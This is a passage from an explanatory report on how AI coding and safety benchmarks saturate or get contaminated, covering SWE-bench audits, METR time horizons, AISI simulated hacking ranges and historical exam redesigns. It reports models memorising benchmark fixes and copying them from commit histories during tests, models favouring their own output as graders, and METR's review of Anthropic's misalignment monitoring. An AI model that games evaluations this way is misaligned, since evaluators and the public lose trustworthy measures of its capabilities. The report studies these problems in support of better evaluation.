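Without memorised answers, no model can score more than 83.6%. Model A is close to that limit, so further improvement could barely raise its score. Model C is much less capable but gets the same score. If a company replaced Model B with Model A, its customers would get a model that is better at programming, but the published score would not change.

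A rising score can mislead as well. The six-point rise before the audit equals 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved about that many near-impossible tasks. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold and test conditions in February 2026.

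Even so, much of the progress since 2023 is real. DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved two-thirds of the disguised tasks, which memory alone is unlikely to explain. Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, gave a weaker argument in reply to critics of benchmarks built from public data. He took the fact that scores start near zero as proof that models don't memorise the answers. This is a fair point about the models of 2023, but OpenAI's examples show that later ones did memorise some.

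### SWE-Bench Pro and its critics

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI tried to prevent both contamination and unfair marking. They assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The original fixes for these tasks averaged 107 lines of code across four files, compared with 33 lines in SWE-bench.

The team publicly released 731 tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences. These licences set conditions on reusing the code, which the team expected would discourage AI companies from training on it. Another 276 tasks used private code bought from start-ups. The team kept a further 858 tasks secret so that it could later check whether models did suspiciously well on the public ones, much as an exam board might hold back an unused paper.

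To make the marking fairer, people rewrote the descriptions, listed the requirements and supplied any function names that the tests expected. These details would have fixed the pylint task. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with them and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the tests might still reject some correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended Pro's public set when it gave up Verified in February. It had found some contamination in that set too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

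An objection appeared the next day on LessWrong, an online forum. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task required a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address.

Another task required a wrong answer. A rule called "is not one of" should return "true" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the project's programmers had got the rule wrong at the time, and the benchmark had copied their test, which expected "false". A later commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and had reported this to the maintainers without getting a reply.

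### The second audit

OpenAI announced its own audit of Pro on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after recommending the benchmark (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). By then, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The starting figure matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 on a medium setting with a spending limit of $2 per task. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on its high setting in the paper's main results. About a third of the 57-point rise could therefore come from the different test conditions.

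For the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as showing that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro (public set), July 2026 |
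|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Tasks found faulty | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests were so lenient that incomplete solutions passed.

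If the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, only 482 sound tasks remain, or 65.9% of the set. The best score, 80.3%, means passing 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those passes must have been on broken ones. Lenient tests can explain up to about 69, since the engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the set. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. The models may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have labelled some sound tasks as broken.

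The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because models were copying fixes during the test from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. This is closer to finding the mark scheme in the exam room than to memorising leaked questions, and it is easier to stop. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access.

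### OpenAI as test taker and auditor

OpenAI had a stake in both audits because its own models are scored on these tests. It publicised the Pro audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics quoted in Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accused the company of changing the test because a rival model, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken it.

OpenAI also stood to gain from the end of Pro. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

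Kaplan had a commercial interest in exposing the GRE's weakness in 1994, but the weakness was real. Pro's faults were real too, since the LessWrong audit found serious ones while OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark. A stake in the result can still influence which faults an auditor looks for. OpenAI chose which Verified tasks to audit by looking at its own model's failures, so it was likely to find tests that lower scores but miss tests that inflate them.

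Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks this time, though it had in 2024. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate the models' scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an "audit trail" that includes this recalculated score, the audit's results and any checks for leaks.

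### What developers report now

Developers had begun attaching warnings to their scores before the July audit. In April 2026 OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's result on Pro with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, describes one such check, which compares a model's successful solutions with the original fixes line by line. This can expose a copied fix, but not a model that has memorised only which file to change or what to call a function.

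Companies also report scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for competitors' models. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but nobody outside the company can check whether the tests are fair.

Some newer public benchmarks don't use existing fixes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written for the benchmark, and that their solutions never became part of the projects' public code. This helps against contamination, but the set is so small that a model able to solve 75% of all such tasks would typically score about four points higher or lower depending on which 113 it got. Other researchers are repairing existing benchmarks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on detecting tests that demand too much, cites SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a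 new version of Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, changes the marking. In this series of benchmarks, maintainers of open-source projects write criteria for whether they would accept a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon was 7 points on the previous version and is 19 on the new one, so the harder tasks discriminate better between those two. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it too has a commercial interest in how people measure coding ability.

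## AI safety tests that models outgrew, 2025–2026

Many benchmarks besides SWE-bench no longer separate the best models reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. When a coding benchmark saturates, the main harm is that customers can't tell which product is better. The stakes are higher when a developer or a government uses a test to judge whether a model is dangerous. In 2025 and 2026, models outgrew several such tests in biology, AI research and hacking.

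### When a lead is too small to mean anything

Suppose two models each solve about 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of those the benchmark could have included, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a lead isn't luck therefore needs a gap of about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5), or about 25 tasks.

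An evaluator who has the results on each task, not just the two total scores, can detect a smaller difference between the models, because both attempted the same tasks. Suppose that on 60 of the 500 tasks, one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models are equally good, those 60 tasks should split between them like coin tosses, and the lead will typically be about √60, or 8 tasks. A lead of about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, is then enough to distinguish them.

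Akhtar and colleagues turned the same idea into a saturation index. R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 if the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 scored 0.9 or more.

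Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of tasks, and the ordinary formula would make these look unsaturated even if the gaps between models were tiny. This calculation for a 500-task benchmark with a best score of 80% shows that the choice makes a large difference.

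| Fifth-best score | Saturation index as published | Index with the ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 76% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 73% | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| 70% | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |

Under the published index, a benchmark whose top five models score between 73% and 80% counts as highly saturated, even though a seven-point gap on 500 tasks is large enough to distinguish the first model from the fifth. When Akhtar and colleagues used the ordinary formula instead, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, so the figure of 29 is a rough count.

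The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Five leading models scoring between 20% and 24% get the same value as five scoring between 76% and 80%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and point out that a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the factors together. Age alone had a weak effect. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

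Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. The gap between 80% and 76% gives an index of 0.90 with 500 tasks but 0.63 with 10,000. The advice to write longer tests can still be right, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the comparison is less certain because the crowdsourced ones were older on average. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference, and neither did keeping the test data private. The evidence on privacy is weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, but the finding is plausible because secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the task.

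### Tests that work only while models fail them

Developers can't safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by having people try to make one, so they use easier substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. A model that fails these almost certainly couldn't help with the real task. Once models pass, the test is no longer useful, because the real task may be much harder and passing doesn't show that a model could help with it.

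In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its biology tests could no longer clearly rule that out. That November, Anthropic wrote in Claude Opus 4.5's system card, the technical report released with the model, that ruling out the next level of danger was also getting harder, partly because the model did so well on the tests used as stand-ins for that danger.

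Anthropic's tests of AI research soon had the same problem. They were meant to show whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which might speed up the development of more capable models. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months. People who use a model every day know things about it that a benchmark misses, but 16 employees are a small group with a stake in the answer, and they were giving a forecast rather than a test result.

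OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Later that year, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that early results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", its top level. A model is at this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction.

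### METR runs short of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has a measure with no fixed maximum, called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. In the simplest case, where the discrimination is 1, a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time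 t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, a quarter at six-hour tasks and three-quarters at 40-minute tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the start of 2026. It gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the set of tasks "nearly saturated".

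The interval is so wide because the set contained few long tasks, and a model's failures on those determine where its curve crosses 50%. If a model completes 14 of 20 tasks longer than eight hours, for example, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Models would succeed half the time on a new task four times as long as the current horizon after a little over seven months.

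Long tasks also take people a lot of time to attempt. METR would need about 4,000 hours of skilled work, or roughly two years of one person's time, to have three people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours. For some long tasks, it has relied on estimates of how long a person would need.

### How solid are the time horizons?

In an outside check of METR's calculations, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is less sensitive to this error because multiplying every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged.

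But a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would take to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

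A larger doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring, and METR itself says that most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, and the companies may define a task differently, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

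METR has begun to test models on work that needs more judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had similarly found that agents inside AI companies did software projects that would take experts days or weeks but were much weaker at strategic judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so models may outgrow these tests too.

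### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The first range that a model completed, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, the model completed 22 steps.

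The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

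Ten attempts are too few to show how much Mythos had improved. A model with a steady 45% success rate would succeed 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and 6 times or more in another quarter. The number of steps completed is more informative, because it distinguishes a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at the start.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The results come from AISI and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

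| Model | Finished runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so Zero Energy went from unbeaten to saturated the first time AISI used it on these models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

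The institute had earlier evidence of how quickly models were improving. In February it estimated that the length of cyber task models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length more than doubles during five months of construction, so a network that is twice as hard as today's models can manage is out of date when it opens.

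Success in 12 runs out of 12 is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network under the test conditions. If the true rate were 78%, a model would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in twenty. But the results do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any given company, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

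Both Astra models always succeeded on Zero Energy, so their success rates reveal little about which is more capable. They still differed in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking about a third as long as the other model. Testers can use such figures for a while after success rates stop being informative, but time and cost also depend on the speed and price of computing.

### Harder tests with room at the top

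Some cyber tests still have tasks that no model can do. The security company Irregular runs one, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This distribution is better than Zero Energy's because it shows a large improvement and leaves room to measure the next one. The difficulty labels are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. There may be too few tasks at each level for these differences to be meaningful, or difficulty for people may not match difficulty for models, as Fithian found for short software tasks. Either way, the label "Elite" doesn't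 indicate how much a model must improve before it can solve a task at that level.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on any single one. Its formula is like the one used in item response theory, but treats each benchmark as one item.

For example, suppose an older model scores 90% on benchmark X and 20% on a harder benchmark, Y. With a discrimination of 1, the model is 2.2 units above X's difficulty and 1.4 units below Y's, so Y is 3.6 units harder than X. A new model that scores 60% on Y is 0.4 units above Y's difficulty, which makes it 1.8 units more capable than the older one. Its expected score on X is 98%, so X alone would show an improvement of only eight points, because the older model was already near the maximum. Including Y lets the index keep measuring progress after X saturates.

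In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that pace.

The index costs little to produce because it reuses other people's results, but contaminated benchmarks or marking errors in those results can distort a model's place on the scale. The index also needs a steady supply of new, harder benchmarks, since no formula can separate two models that score 99% on everything.

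Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each extra point means the same increase in capability, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. A higher score can still show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so it's risky to conclude from the index that progress is speeding up.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study that used the index to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The study estimated that the pace since October 2025 was about twice the earlier pace, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The interval covers the uncertainty in the estimate, but it doesn't show whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

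### Experts who grade real work

Another replacement is to give models work that an organisation needs and have its staff mark the results. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own research, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index.

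So two models that score about the same on a combination of benchmarks can differ a lot in useful work, or at least in Epoch's work. The graders could also describe what went wrong, which an automatic test that checks only the final answer can't do. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

This method leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it's slow. If a grader needs two hours for each piece of work, ten tasks from six models take 120 hours, or three working weeks, and every new model adds 20 hours. Few organisations can afford to grade hundreds of tasks, so the scores have large standard errors. The tasks also reflect one employer's needs, and another team of graders might set a different standard. Using a model as the grader would be much cheaper, but Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better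 human work.

Expert grading is more limited for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators cannot ask a model for a working weapon and grade the result as they would a research report.

### Assuming a capability until tests rule it out

When tests were inconclusive, Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 treated the model as if it had the dangerous capability. This reverses the burden of proof, so a weak test may now lead a developer to restrict a model more than necessary, whereas before it could lead them to release a dangerous model with too little protection. Overprotection is the better error because an attack could do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction.

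Users bear part of the burden. OpenAI says Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. Some of those accounts probably belong to people who defend networks, and their work can look much like an attacker's.

A strict classification also doesn't settle whether a release is safe, because safety depends on the safeguards that follow. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figure could be much lower.

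A precautionary label also carries little information. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. Critical is the highest level, so if every later model receives it too, no one will be able to tell from the rating whether the danger has grown, and developers will still need a test that measures this.

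### How far outsiders can trust the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want to release the models they are testing. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to their training or to Anthropic's safeguards.

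METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

The next review relied heavily on such access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence. This gave outsiders more than OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit did, which included no verdicts on individual tasks, but they still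 have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's claim may not last. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm depends on tests the model fails, and by December both Astra models had passed the hardest network AISI had built.

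## How long adaptation took and what forms it took

ETS took almost 17 years to replace the GRE format whose weakness Kaplan had exposed, while OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. A fair comparison of such figures requires the same starting and finishing points for each case.

In the table below, a technology is in common use once about half of test takers have access to it or the testing body adopts it. A warning is the earliest known argument that the test was vulnerable or out of date. The table records a failure only if there is evidence that scores had become unreliable or uninformative, or that the test could not go ahead. An emergency measure is a stopgap, such as suspending the test. A redesign is lasting if the institution still uses its main features, even if the redesign was a return to an older format.

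A question mark means the date is rough, an earlier one may exist, or it is too soon to know whether a change will last. The pandemic cases have no technology date, and neither do the AI cases, where the technology is the test taker.

| Case | Technology in common use | First warning | First demonstrated failure | First emergency measure | Lasting redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus, calculators | By 1978; graphing, about 1995? | 1975? | None | None | 1995 |
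| SAT, calculators | By 1978 | 1975? | None | None | March 1994 |
| GCSE mathematics, calculators | By mid-1990s? | Mid-1990s? | None | None | 2000 |
| GRE, reused questions | 1993 | 1991 or 1992? | Autumn 1994 | December 1994 | August 2011 |
| GRE in East Asia, question websites | About 2000? | December 1994 | August 2002? | October 2002 | August 2011 |
| SAT abroad, leaked tests | About 2000? | Not known | May 2013? | May 2013 | 2023 |
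| GCSE coursework, copying and home help | By 2005 | By 2005? | 2005? | 2009? | 2017 |
| A-level coursework, chatbots | 2023? | 2023? | 2026? | Spring 2023 | None yet |
| A-level exams, pandemic | – | – | March 2020 | March 2020 | Summer 2022 |
| Dartmouth admissions, pandemic | – | – | Spring 2020 | 2020 | February 2024 |
| LSAT at home | May 2020 | Not known | August 2025? | October 2025 | August 2026? |
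| SWE-bench Verified | – | August 2024 | February 2026 | February 2026 | None yet |
| METR's long tasks | – | Early 2026? | May 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026? |
| AISI's simulated networks | – | February 2026? | April 2026 | None | None yet |

### When calculators became common

Pocket calculators cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s and as little as $8 by 1976 (Everill, 2025, *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*). In 1975 there was about one for every nine Americans. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) reports that by the 1977–78 national assessment, even among nine-year-olds, 75% had access to one.

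In 1975 a national committee suggested that pupils from eighth grade, at about thirteen, should have calculators in exams, according to EdTech Magazine's *TI-30 Launched Electronic Calculating in the Math Classroom* (2016). The warning date is therefore 1975, although the committee was calling for change more than predicting that exams would fail.

Graphing calculators spread more slowly. They had been on sale since 1985, but West (1991), in *Graphing Calculator Lending New Insight Into Intricacies of Math, Advocates Say*, found no hard figures on how many schools used them. Horizon Research's *Instructional Resources* reports that 40% of American high school mathematics classes used them in 1993 and 77% in 2000. If the share rose steadily, it passed half in about 1995, the year AP Calculus began to require them. That estimate is doubtful because the survey counted classes that used the calculators,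 not students who owned one.

### How long each step took

| Case | From failure to emergency measure | From emergency measure to lasting redesign |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, after Kaplan's experiment | Days | 16 years 8 months |
| GRE in East Asia | 8 weeks | 8 years 10 months |
| SAT abroad | Same month | About 10 years |
| GCSE coursework | About 4 years | About 8 years |
| A-level exams | Same day | Just over 2 years |
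| Dartmouth admissions | Months at most | Between 3 and 4 years |
| LSAT at home | About 2 months | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same day | None after 9 months |

ETS ended computer testing for the GRE in East Asia in October 2002, eight weeks after its August announcement. It had spent a year investigating before the announcement.

How long the second step took depended largely on whether the institution had an older format to return to. LSAC already used test centres, England's exam boards knew how to run exams, and Dartmouth could ask for scores again. Returning to these formats took between ten months and just under four years, while the new formats for the GRE and SAT took between nine and seventeen years. GCSE coursework was the exception, because exams were available throughout but the authorities first tried controlled assessment.

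The calculator cases had no demonstrated failure from which to measure how long adaptation took. AP Calculus first allowed calculators in 1983, returned to calculator-free exams in 1985, and required graphing calculators in 1995, so the change took twelve years from the first date or ten from the second. Students first used calculators on the SAT about three and a half years after the decision to allow them. Calculators probably had to wait for the rest of the SAT's overhaul. Education Week reported that the overhaul also made the test half an hour longer and removed the antonym questions.

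SWE-Bench Pro lasted four and a half months as OpenAI's recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified. METR published results on harder tasks about six months after warning that its longest measurements were unreliable. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it in every completed run.

### Which responses lasted

| Response | Temporary | Lasting so far |
|---|---|---|
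| Ban the tool | AP Calculus, 1985–92; calculator-free portion of a later paper SAT | Calculator-free GCSE papers; ban on computer algebra in the SAT |
| Permit the tool and redesign | Scientific calculators in AP Calculus, 1983–84 | AP Calculus since 1995; SAT since 1994 |
| Restore supervision | Controlled assessment | GCSE exams in place of coursework; LSAT test centres |
| Hide or rotate items | Single-use GRE papers in East Asia, 2002–11 | GRE sets since 2011; separate SAT question sets |
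| Suspend the test | GRE, 1994; SAT in South Korea, 2013; English exams, 2020–21 | None |
| Use another measure | Teachers' grades; SWE-Bench Pro | Optional test scores at most American colleges |
| Write harder items | AISI's Zero Energy | METR's new tasks, perhaps |

Suspensions were short because universities still needed scores, but bans can last. Bans are also the quickest response, because an exam board only has to write to schools. The TI-92, a calculator with a computer algebra system, was on sale in the United States by mid-1995. By July 1996 the Scottish Examination Board had banned it from the next year's exams, according to Tes' *Exam hall ban on super calculator* (1996). But a ban works only if supervisors can spot the tool. Countryman and Wilson stopped restricting calculators in their own school tests partly because some students wore calculator watches.

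Several of the lasting formats combine more than one response to technology. AP Calculus bans calculators from one part and requires them in another. According to The Conversation's *The rise and possible fall of the graphing calculator*, the exam's questions tested almost nothing but the use of rules before 1995 and tested understanding much more afterwards. The 2011 GRE rotated its question sets and dropped antonyms and analogies.

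### Emergency measures were quick and most redesigns were slow

This is partly true by definition, since a measure that takes ten years isn't an emergency response, but the gap is still striking. ETS suspended the GRE within days of seeing Kaplan's list, then kept the same basic design until 2011. One likely reason for the delay is that the emergency measure relieved the pressure to redesign the test. Once ETS had moved East Asia to paper, it could keep running the profitable and convenient computer test elsewhere, at least until the leaks spread.

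GCSE coursework fits only half of the pattern of a quick stopgap followed by a slow redesign, because even the stopgap took four years. The LSAT also departs from it, because its redesign took only ten months. The three calculator cases involved no emergency, and METR and AISI produced replacements quickly by the standards of exam bodies.

### Institutions did not always wait for harm

ETS's handling of the GRE is the clearest case of an institution responding too little to warnings. Its test developers foresaw the problem before the computerized test launched, and Kaplan demonstrated it in 1994, but ETS still made the GRE computer-only in 1999. Ofqual went ahead with its grading model in 2020 despite a warning about schools whose results were improving. OpenAI warned of contamination when it released SWE-bench Verified, then relied on the benchmark for the next 18 months.

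The response to calculators is strong evidence against the pattern. Although no one had shown that the AP or SAT exams were failing, the College Board sponsored Kupin and Whittington's survey of college teachers in 1988, and ETS ran large trials before changing either exam. England's exam boards issued rules on chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in 2025 because its biology tests could no longer rule out a danger, although it had no evidence that the danger was real.

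People can also easily overrate warnings in hindsight, because they remember the ones that came true. An exam body that acted on every warning would have made some bad changes. In the 1970s, for example, many parents and teachers expected calculators to ruin children's arithmetic. In the studies Suydam reviewed, pupils taught with calculators did at least as well as others, even when tested without calculators.

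### Fairness and cost explain only some delays

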